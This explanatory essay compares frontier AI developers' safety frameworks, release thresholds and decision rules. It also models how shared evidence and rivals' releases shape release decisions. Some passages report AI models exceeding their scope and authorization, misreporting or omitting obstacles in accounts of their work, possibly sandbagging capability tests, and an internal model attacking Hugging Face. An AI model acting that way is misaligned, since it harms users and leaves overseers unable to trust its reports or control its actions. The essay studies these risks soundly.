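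xAI gives a number where the others give an adjective. Its 2025 framework requires that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This makes it easier for an outsider to check whether xAI kept its promise, provided xAI publishes the test. But the number limits answers, not harm. Suppose the model answers 5% of attempts at random. A person who tries 20 times then has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer may be of little use, but a limit on the answer rate clearly can't serve as a limit on the chance of a disaster.

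### Who makes the decision

All five companies leave the final decision to people inside the company. At OpenAI, for example, staff run automated tests before release, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from across the company. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask outside experts to study it in more depth.

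The preset scores do not bind the group. OpenAI writes that the decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This flexibility makes sense because a test may contain mistakes or miss what a skilled attacker could get from the model. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Always following the score would sometimes be less cautious than using judgment.

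After judging the capability, the group judges the safeguards. Staff prepare a second report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject it, and a safety committee of the board oversees them.

OpenAI does not say in advance how certain the group has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, argues that the sections on safeguards state almost nothing about the level of assurance, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair about the lack of numbers, since "sufficiently minimize" could describe safeguards that stop 90% of serious attempts or 99.9%. But under the framework, OpenAI still can't skip the tests or release a "High" model without any safeguards.

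The newer governance framework adds a requirement that OpenAI record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If regulators can see these records, they will know much more than the public does about how OpenAI reached a decision. OpenAI also applies "appropriate safety margins", but the framework doesn't set a fixed amount of acceptable risk.

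### One biology model under five policies

Suppose a new model gives a science graduate substantial help towards making a known biological weapon, well beyond what textbooks, an internet search or the tools of 2021 could provide. The model can't invent a new pathogen or do the laboratory work itself, and all five companies accept these findings.

OpenAI would rate the model "High". Its threshold covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, and it defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The company would need safeguards against misuse and strong security before release. The model would not be "Critical", because a model at that level can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process with suitable equipment.

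Anthropic's category for known weapons fits the example almost exactly, as it covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic would then have to judge whether its safeguards keep the risk of catastrophe low. It has already made this judgment for Mythos Preview, rating the risk in this category as "very low but not negligible" with its mitigations in place.

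Google DeepMind's threshold also requires that the model's help to people with low to medium resources result in additional expected harm at a severe scale. A graduate might get excellent advice and still have no laboratory, materials or practical skill, so Google DeepMind's staff would have to estimate how often such help leads to a real attack. They could reasonably conclude that the model is close to the threshold but not over it.

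Meta's answer depends on whether the model offers significant help or makes an otherwise impossible attack possible. The graduate's case sounds like significant help, so Meta would hold the model back until its mitigations worked. But if Meta's experts decided that no graduate could succeed without the model, and that many could with it, the text suggests that Meta would stop development. A disagreement about whether the graduate could succeed without the model would therefore matter much more at Meta than at OpenAI.

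At xAI, the model's ability would matter mainly as a reason to add filters. The model would pass xAI's test if the filters and its own refusals kept harmful answers below one in 20. Someone could also pass the test by choosing easier requests, so the result depends heavily on who writes them.

In practice, all five policies allow the company to release the model once it has added safeguards it considers adequate. They differ in the label they use, the evidence they require and what happens before the safeguards are in place. An open-weight release would be much harder to justify under any of them.

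### What the developers did with real models

The developers have made similar decisions about biology, even though they word their thresholds differently. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, then called ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, also as a precaution. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for weapons of mass destruction, meaning that the model may be approaching the threshold. Around the same time, xAI added filters for biological and chemical weapons to Grok 4.

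These companies used different labels, but each released its model with added safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave nearly the same reason. Neither had proof that its model had crossed a threshold, but each decided to act as if it had. OpenAI has since described this as its usual practice when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed one.

Meta is harder to compare. It released Llama 4 as open weights in April 2025. Meta's framework allowed a release only if the model's risk was moderate or lower, so the release implies that Meta didn't think Llama 4 offered significant help with such weapons. But it is only weak evidence of what Meta would have done with a model as capable as the ones its rivals tested that summer.

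The other developers have continued to follow this pattern. In November 2026, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "High" in biology and released them with safeguards. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of hacking risks, but apparently had no objection to a general release on biological grounds. It believed that the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would have remained low, "with substantial uncertainty", even under general release.

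Few ordinary customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a filter can refuse these requests without ruining the product for most people. This probably makes it easier for developers to agree about biology. In cybersecurity, blocks also hinder defenders, so developers that agree about the danger can still disagree about how much useful work to block.

The agreement on biology may also hide large differences in how well the safeguards work, and outsiders can't easily check the label. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that these models deserved a "Critical" rating in biology, but he wasn't confident. He worried that the models might recognise the tests or deliberately do badly on them.

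### Two readings of the same words

Anthropic interprets its threshold for novel weapons less literally than the wording allows. The threshold covers giving capable, well-supported teams significant help towards weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic has remarked that on a "very literal reading" this threshold would already be met.

Anthropic's threshold depends on what counts as significant help. An AI model that finds papers, checks calculations and writes software can save almost any team of scientists a great deal of time. The threshold is very low if saving time counts, but high if the model has to supply some rare insight that the team lacks. The second reading is closer to the rule's purpose, which is to catch models that make a disaster more likely, but it also gives Anthropic more room to decide that a model hasn't crossed the threshold.

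A similar question came up over automated research. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted. It still judged the model to be below the threshold, because it attributed the gains to causes other than AI speeding up the research. No capability test can show what caused the gains, and Anthropic said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

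At OpenAI, the argument has been about hacking. A model is "Critical" in this area if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It is also "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, people disputed whether an internal OpenAI model had already met this definition. Those who think the model was "Critical" can point out that it attacked a real company, not a simulation, while pursuing a broader goal. Others can answer that one successful attack doesn't show that it could defeat many well-protected systems, or that its methods were not new enough. Both arguments fit the text because OpenAI has not precisely defined "many", "hardened" or "novel".

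OpenAI's public statements support the narrower reading. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High", and that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated "Critical". If OpenAI had designated the July model "Critical", its framework would have required it to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

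In November, OpenAI read the same definition more broadly. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts in an internal test on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular also saw the new model find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

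Discretion in interpreting a threshold's wording can make a company more careful as well as less. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" and tightened its default limits on risky requests, although a strict reader could say that a model that fails against every fully protected target isn't "Critical". Infobae reports that OpenAI accepted that, as a result, the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for some cybersecurity work that it permits.

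### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also withhold a model for reasons outside its capability thresholds. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had released at the start of the month. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

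These faults concern how the model behaves when it does a job. A model that exceeds its instructions may delete files it was only supposed to read. If it also gives a misleading account of its work, the user may not notice. A model can have either fault without being better at hacking or biology than its predecessor. A "Critical" rating alone can't explain the decision, since OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra at that level.

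OpenAI's framework addresses behaviour but sets no pass mark for it. It lists ways the company can show that it has guarded against a misaligned model, including evidence that the model reliably follows instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and deals honestly with users, but places them under alignment, separate from the assessment of dangerous capabilities. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet "our safety standards".

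The next release makes those standards hard to infer. OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra ready and released it on 17 November. In OpenAI's own tests, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it had met when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault.

The earlier model may have been much worse, OpenAI may have relied on better monitoring for the new one, or it may have accepted a fault that it had rejected two months earlier. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in all internal uses that involve tools, and in most other settings. But without comparable results for GPT-6.1, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

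Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a cautious decision that a policy limited to formal thresholds would not have required. Anthropic's policy likewise did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study first published in December 2025. They gave each framework a percentage score against 65 criteria based on how other safety-critical industries manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

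Even the best framework earned only about a third of the available points. The researchers calculated that a company could score 52% by copying the best existing practice on each criterion. A company could therefore improve its framework a great deal without inventing anything, for example by copying OpenAI's fixed baseline for biology or xAI's use of a number that outsiders can check.

The other 48% would require practices that no company had fully adopted. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical risk tolerance. Companies can't fill that gap by copying competitors, because none had written down its acceptable level of risk precisely enough to earn full marks.

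The study scores documents, so it can't show how carefully a company behaves. A developer with a vague framework may still make cautious decisions, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and one with a detailed framework may interpret it leniently. The percentages also depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them, so a framework that scores 30% isn't necessarily half as safe as one that scores 60%.

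## Why can better shared evidence leave the decisions as far apart as before?

Two developers can agree completely about how dangerous an AI model is and still disagree about whether to release it if they accept different amounts of risk. A short calculation shows how, using invented figures because developers don't publish the real ones.

### A simple rule for releasing a model

Suppose that releasing a model would bring a benefit B, and that there is a probability p that the release leads to a catastrophe with a loss of L. The expected loss is p times L, so a 2% chance of losing $100 billion counts as an expected loss of $2 billion. A developer that weighs benefits against expected losses will release the model if

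B > p × L

Dividing both sides by L gives p < B/L, so B/L is the developer's limit, the highest probability of catastrophe it will accept. A developer that expects a benefit of $1 billion and puts the loss from a catastrophe at $100 billion has a limit of 1%. A second developer that assumes the same loss but expects a benefit of $3 billion has a limit of 3%. If both agree that p is 2%, the first withholds its model and the second releases its own, even though neither is mistaken about the facts.

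Companies can differ just as much over L. A company can't lose more than it owns, however much harm it causes to other people. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause $500 billion of damage, and the release would bring a benefit of $1 billion. The company's limit is 2% if it counts only its own losses, but 0.2% if it counts everyone's. A company may also count benefits it doesn't earn, such as the attacks its customers prevent, which would raise its limit.

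A shared capability test helps developers agree about p, but it doesn't determine how a company should value its revenue or whether it should give a stranger's losses the same weight as its own.

### The same ability with different safeguards

Two equally capable models can differ in p, because p is the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose each model would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe without safeguards. One developer's safeguards cut this to 0.5%, and the other's cut it to 3%. If both developers have a limit of 2%, only the first should release its model.

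These two developers should not average their estimates of p. The average of 0.5% and 3% is 1.75%, which is below the limit, so both would release, one of them with a 3% risk. They can sensibly combine their estimates of the 10%, since that figure describes an ability their models share, but each has to test its own safeguards.

### When the most optimistic estimate decides

Nobody can observe p directly, so each developer relies on an estimate that may be too high or too low. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how such errors can change the outcome when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone.

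In the mathematical model, each person wants what is best for everyone, estimates the value of a step, and takes it if the estimate is positive. The errors are random and as likely to be too low as too high. But if the step is harmful, one person who overestimates its value badly enough will still take it. Whether the step is taken therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to rise as the number of people grows.

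When several people can each take a step on their own judgment, the chance that someone wrongly takes it grows with the number of people. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the step is harmful by an amount equal to one standard deviation (the typical size) of the errors in people's estimates of its value. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

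The idea comes from auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate. People who could each act alone can make a similar correction by considering that being the only one in favour would suggest their estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the size of this correction in one version of their model. If only one person can act, they should go ahead when their estimate of the value is above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, above one standard deviation.

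Real cases seldom involve only errors. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy from public scrutiny and fuelled the Cold War. They may have underestimated the danger, but they may also have cared more about public scrutiny than the governments did, and a better estimate of the danger would not have changed that.

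Acting alone can also do good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, cites their admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Mavericks have brought about much progress, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues answer that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons, so the curse could have pushed them closer to the right balance. This answer seems fair, but it means we can't assume a lone release was a mistake just because other developers held back.

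In the original model of the curse, the step has the same value whoever takes it. The curse applies most directly to open-weight releases, because once one developer publishes a model's weights, everyone can use its abilities. When developers keep their models on their own servers, each release has its own safeguards and its own p.

### Five developers and one estimate

Suppose that five developers have equally capable models and equally good safeguards, and that the true p is 2% for each. Every developer makes its own estimate, which is typically wrong by a factor of two. About two-thirds of the estimates fall between 1% and 4%. (In technical terms, the estimates are independent and lognormal, with a median of 2% and a log standard deviation of ln 2.)

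If all five developers have a limit of 1%, none of them should release. But each has about a 16% chance of estimating p at less than 1% and releasing by mistake. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so there is about a 58% chance that at least one releases.

The developers could instead pool their five estimates by taking the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together. An estimate of twice the true value then cancels out an estimate of half the true value. If the estimates are independent, pooling them divides the typical error, measured on a log scale, by the square root of five, or about 2.2. The pooled estimate then has only about a 1.3% chance of falling below 1% and leading to a mistaken release.

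They could also correct for the curse without talking to each other. If each released only when its own estimate was below 0.5%, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 58% to about 11%. But the correction works well only if nearly all of them make it. If one of the five kept releasing at any estimate below 1%, the chance would be about 23%.

If one developer has a limit of 3% and the other four keep their limit of 1%, pooling raises the chance that at least one releases from about 86% to about 90%.

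Pooling evidence corrects overestimates of risk as well as underestimates. The true p is 2%, so the developer with the 3% limit should release by its own standard. Using only its own estimate, it releases about 72% of the time and otherwise holds back because it has overestimated the risk. With the more accurate pooled estimate, it releases about 90% of the time. Pooling also lowers the chance that at least one of the four stricter developers releases from about 50% to 1.3%, but this hardly affects the overall result because the developer with the 3% limit usually releases anyway.

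Better evidence has helped all five do what they intended, but they intended different things. Even if they knew for certain that p was 2%, four would hold back and one would release every time.

The result changes if p lies outside the range between the lowest and highest limits. This table keeps four developers at 1% and one at 3%, and varies the true p:

| True p | At least one releases: separate estimates | At least one releases: pooled estimate | Decisions differ: separate estimates | Decisions differ: pooled estimate |
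|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 50% | 1% |
| 2% | 86% | 90% | 86% | 89% |
| 4% | 40% | 18% | 40% | 18% |
| 6% | 17% | 1% | 17% | 1% |

When p is 0.5%, pooling leads the developers to the same decision because nearly every pooled estimate is below all of their limits. When p is 6%, pooling stops nearly all of them from releasing. When p is 4%, it is above every limit, but not by much, and the pooled estimate still falls below 3% about 18% of the time. A shared finding reliably stops every developer only if its estimate of p exceeds the highest limit by more than the estimate's likely error.

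These results depend on the errors being independent. A shared test makes it easier for developers to agree, but if the test is flawed, their estimates will all be wrong in the same direction and pooling can't correct them. For example, if half of the variance in the log errors comes from a shared source, the chance that five developers with a 1% limit release on a mistaken pooled estimate is about 10%, compared with 1.3% if the errors are independent.

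### When should two estimates become one?

Pooling also assumes that developers are willing to revise their estimates when they see each other's. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that rational people must reach the same probability under certain conditions.

Aumann's theorem concerns two people who start with the same priors, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private information. Each then learns something different and updates. If their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

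In Aumann's example, two people have a coin that may be biased, and both start out considering every degree of bias equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw. They now have the same evidence, one head and one tail, and both change their estimate to 1/2.

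Agreement is harder if neither person knows how many times the other has tossed the coin. Three heads and one tail also lead to an estimate of 2/3, so neither can tell from the number alone whether it came from one toss or four. Each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses, and they may still disagree after one exchange. According to the theorem, they would reach the same figure if they kept exchanging revised estimates.

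If two developers announce estimates of 1% and 3%, neither figure shows whether it comes from a week of testing or a year. The developers would learn more by sharing their results and reasoning as well, but a detailed account of how a model could help someone carry out an attack might be useful to attackers.

The conditions also require more than each person knowing the other's estimate. Aumann gives an example in which the estimates are 1/2 and 1/3 and each person knows the other's. They can go on disagreeing because the person whose estimate is 1/3 isn't sure the other person knows it. Competing companies may not even believe each other's estimates, since a company that wants to release a model has a reason to understate its risk.

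Developers may not have the same priors either. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people in practical disagreements start from identical priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued, however, that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities, but he didn't consider that conclusive because each may suspect the other of bias or of ignoring unpleasant information. Developers have few past disasters to learn from, so a company that began by thinking an AI catastrophe very unlikely can still think so after seeing the same tests as everyone else.

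### From agreed probabilities to agreed actions

Even if all of Aumann's conditions hold, the developers have agreed only on the probability p. If one developer's limit is 1% and the other's is 3%, they would still make different release decisions when p is 2%.

Economists have extended the theorem from probabilities to decisions, but only by assuming that people would take the same action if they had the same information. Tarbush (2013), in *Agreeing on decisions*, sets out Michael Bacharach's version, which applies to such "like-minded" people. They must also follow the sure-thing principle, which means that if they would release a model whether an unfinished test turned out well or badly, they should be willing to release it without knowing the result. If these conditions hold and their actions are common knowledge, they must all take the same action.

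Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum found a flaw in the original proof, which required each person's decision rule to cover information that the person could never have. Tarbush fixed this by adding hypothetical situations to the mathematics. Aumann and Hart gave their own corrected version in *Agreeing on Decisions*, and it also applies only to like-minded people.

Developers with different limits are not like-minded in this sense, so the theorem gives us no reason to expect them to make the same decision. If they have shared everything they know and still disagree about releasing the same model, more testing may not help. They would make more progress by asking which benefits and losses each of them is counting.

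### Telling accuracy and tolerance apart

A developer that estimates p at 1% and has a limit of 2% will release, and so will one that estimates 4% and has a limit of 5%. Outsiders can't infer a developer's estimate or its limit from the release alone.

In medicine, researchers have separated the accuracy of people's estimates from their tolerance for error. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) examines how radiologists in American veterans' hospitals diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. A radiologist has to judge how likely the patient is to have pneumonia, and then decide how high that probability must be to justify a diagnosis. The paper uses "skill" to mean the accuracy of the judgment and "preferences" to mean how much worse the radiologist considers a missed case than an unnecessary diagnosis.

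Chan and colleagues used about 4.7 million X-rays that 3,199 radiologists had read between 1999 and 2015. The emergency departments usually gave each X-ray to whoever was on call, so radiologists working at the same place and time saw similar patients, almost as if the patients had been assigned at random. For each radiologist, the researchers calculated the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia and the share whose pneumonia was missed, meaning they went home without a diagnosis but received one within ten days.

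The radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. A difference in caution alone can't explain this, because if all the radiologists were equally skilled, the more cautious ones would have diagnosed more patients and missed fewer cases. Some radiologists must have been worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

The researchers then built a statistical model to estimate each radiologist's skill and preferences. They measured skill as the correlation between what the radiologist perceived and the patient's true condition. The correlation averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists treated a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, with a range from 5.6 to 7.9.

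Giving every radiologist average skill would have reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in missed cases by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences would have reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29%, with no significant effect on the variation in missed cases. Someone who saw only the different diagnosis rates might have attributed them entirely to preferences and overlooked the larger effect of skill.

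Chan and colleagues simulated a rule that made every radiologist use the same cut-off for a diagnosis, and found that patients would be worse off overall. Less skilled radiologists diagnose more people because they know they might miss something, and a common cut-off would stop them from making these extra diagnoses. Combining two radiologists' readings worked much better, closing about 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis. This is probably the most that pooling could achieve, since two radiologists at the same hospital may make similar mistakes.

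This suggests that a common limit on p would not be enough for AI developers if some of them estimate p much less accurately than others. A developer with a crude estimate should leave a larger margin below the limit. But pooling has a weaker effect on developers than on radiologists if the developers differ mainly in B and L. The radiologists' preferences varied fairly little, and all of them considered a missed case much worse than an unnecessary diagnosis. We don't know whether developers' limits are similarly close.

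The researchers couldn't observe unnecessary diagnoses directly, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. They could count a missed case only if the patient came back to a veterans' facility. The exact percentages depend on the statistical model's assumptions, though the finding that skill varied does not. What the researchers call a preference may partly be a mistaken belief, for example if a radiologist overestimates their own skill. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary of the research, adds that hospitals often can't observe skill, so it would be difficult to set each radiologist's cut-off to match their skill.

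Nobody could repeat this study with real AI releases. Each company makes only a few major release decisions a year, all about its own models, and there are too few catastrophes to show who estimated p well. A more practical test would be to give several companies' safety teams the same evidence about the same imaginary model and ask each for an estimate of p and a decision. If the estimates were close but the decisions differed, that would be good evidence that the companies' limits differ. The test still wouldn't show whose estimates were accurate, and companies might answer more cautiously than they would with a real product and revenue at stake.

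### What the simple rule leaves out

A release could lead to many harms of different sizes, but the rule treats a catastrophe as one event with one size of loss. A developer might accept a 5% chance of a costly cyberattack but not a 0.1% chance of a pandemic. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay much more than $1 billion to avoid that risk, especially if the damage were irreversible, so they would want a limit well below B/L.

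The rule also allows only two choices, but each form of restricted release has its own B and p. So a developer whose limit rules out a public release may still give the model to vetted defenders.

Test results can affect B as well as p. Suppose a new test shows that a model is better than expected at finding software flaws. A developer might double its estimate of p from 1% to 2%, because attackers could use the ability, but also raise its estimate of B from $1 billion to $2.5 billion, because defenders could use it too. With a loss of $100 billion, its limit on p would rise from 1% to 2.5%. If the developer had been undecided, it would now release the model, because its limit rose more than p did. Another developer might expect few defenders to use the model in time, and decide against release after seeing the same test.

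The rule's largest omission is competition. It compares a release with no release, but a rival may be about to release a similar model. Suppose the rival's model would be just as likely to cause a catastrophe, and a second release would add no further risk. The developer then faces an expected loss of p times L whether or not it releases. Releasing adds the benefit B without changing that loss, so the developer gains by releasing however large p is.

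*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of a race to build artificial general intelligence, finds the same cancellation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between countries, finds more hope: both can rationally pause if they are almost level and would lose more in a catastrophe than they expect to gain from the race. In a race, a developer that takes the danger seriously may still release if it expects its rivals to go ahead without it.

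## How does one developer's release change what the others accept?

After one developer releases a capable model, others can argue that releasing a similar one would add little risk. This argument is often sound for a single release, but it can justify a series of releases that together create far more risk than any of the developers would have accepted at the start.

### How each release can add less while the total grows

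Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use an AI model for a serious cyberattack. Several developers have equally capable models, and each developer's safeguards stop 90% of the people who try. When only one model is available, 100 people get help. If a second developer releases its model, the other 900 can try again, and 90 of them get help.

| Models available | People newly able to get help | Total able to get help |
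|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 190 |
| 3 | 81 | 271 |
| 4 | 73 | 344 |
| 5 | 66 | 410 |

If every developer is willing to release a model that helps no more than 100 additional people, all five will release. The later developers pass this test more easily than the first one did. Yet the five models together help 410 additional people, four times what the first developer accepted, and nobody decided that this total was acceptable. The total would grow faster if each model were slightly more capable than the last, as new models usually are.

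The calculation assumes that the companies' safeguards fail independently. If the same 100 skilled people could get past any company's safeguards, and nobody else could, the second model wouldn't give anyone new access to harmful help. Real safeguards probably fall between these two cases, since some tricks work on several companies' models and others don't. So even a developer that knows a rival's model is equally capable has to estimate how many people could get harmful help from its own model but not from the rival's.

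### How the choice of baseline can reverse a decision

Suppose experts expect 40 serious attacks a year with the tools of 2021, 120 with today's public models, and 130 if a developer releases its new model. The developer refuses to release any model that adds more than 50 attacks a year. The same forecasts give different counts for this model, depending on what the developer compares it with. Compared with 2021, the total rises by 90, so the developer must hold the model back. Compared with today, the total rises by ten, so the developer can release it. If the developer expects a rival to release an equally capable model in three months, it might count only the extra attacks in those three months, which is two or three.

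Developers use inconsistent baselines, and a single company may use several. The table draws on OpenAI's 2025 framework, the 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Meta's 2025 framework.

| Developer | What it is judging | What it compares with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help with known biological weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | "High" capability in AI self-improvement | Its own researchers in 2024 |
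| OpenAI | Whether its safeguards are sufficient | Other developers' models and their safeguards |
| Anthropic | Help with novel biological or chemical weapons | The best AI models of 2023, given as an example |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Past and expected progress without much help from AI |
| Meta | Help towards a catastrophic attack | Existing tools and resources |

Capable chatbots appeared between 2021 and 2023, so the choice of baseline year matters. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already give counts as new under OpenAI's 2021 biology baseline but not under Anthropic's 2023 baseline. However, the two companies apply these baselines to different kinds of weapons.

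A fixed baseline is better for judging how dangerous an ability is, because the answer doesn't change when a rival releases something, but judging what difference one release would make calls for a current baseline. A developer can reasonably use both, as OpenAI does, but it should decide in advance which one it will base the release decision on, so that it can't choose whichever baseline permits what it already wants to do.

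When Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026, it had to choose a baseline for measuring faster progress. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI research tools kept it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement and a steady pace may just continue. That choice is reasonable, but the same case would have crossed the threshold if Anthropic had compared progress with what it would have been without the tools.

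### OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers the case in which another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
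- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. Under the clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI included the third condition to avoid such a "race to the bottom", but being more protective than a careless rival may not require much. If the rival's safeguards stop 50% of attackers, OpenAI could lower its own from 99% to 60% and still meet that condition.

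The condition on overall risk should rule out a drop that large. In the earlier example, the rival's model already helps 500 of the 1,000 attackers. OpenAI's model would help another five if its safeguards stopped 99% of the rest, 25 if they stopped 95%, and 200 if they stopped 60%. But OpenAI has not said whether an increase from five to 25 would be "meaningful", and several companies could each make a change of that size.

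The duty to acknowledge a change publicly is probably the most useful of the three, since outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had lowered its requirements. However, a rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any formal change. OpenAI's advisory group considers other companies' models when it judges safeguards, and the three conditions don't apply to that judgment.

OpenAI may change the clause when it finishes rewriting the framework, which it does not seem to have done by early December. OpenAI's separate governance framework rules out deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce the risk enough, and it makes no exception for a rival's release.

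### Anthropic's narrower promise to delay

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures (PC Gamer quotes the original wording). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Those requirements did not depend on what other developers did.

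The third version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel biological weapons, it recommends that every leading developer present a strong argument that its model won't make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely. This would probably require safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat. On its own, Anthropic promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

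Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors. The version of July 2026 describes three situations:

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
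| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

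"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example because they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model that was extremely dangerous only because of its skill at hacking or biology would not trigger either promise to delay.

Even for highly capable models, Anthropic has promised to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are all careful, which leaves a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to build such a model at the same time, and one competitor has poor safeguards. Neither condition is met, so Anthropic has made no promise to delay, though this is probably when outsiders would most want one.

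The evidence may also be hard to get. Suppose four competitors are all careful, but each has only an 80% chance of convincing Anthropic of that. If those chances are independent, there is only a 41% chance that Anthropic will be convinced about all four. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgment.

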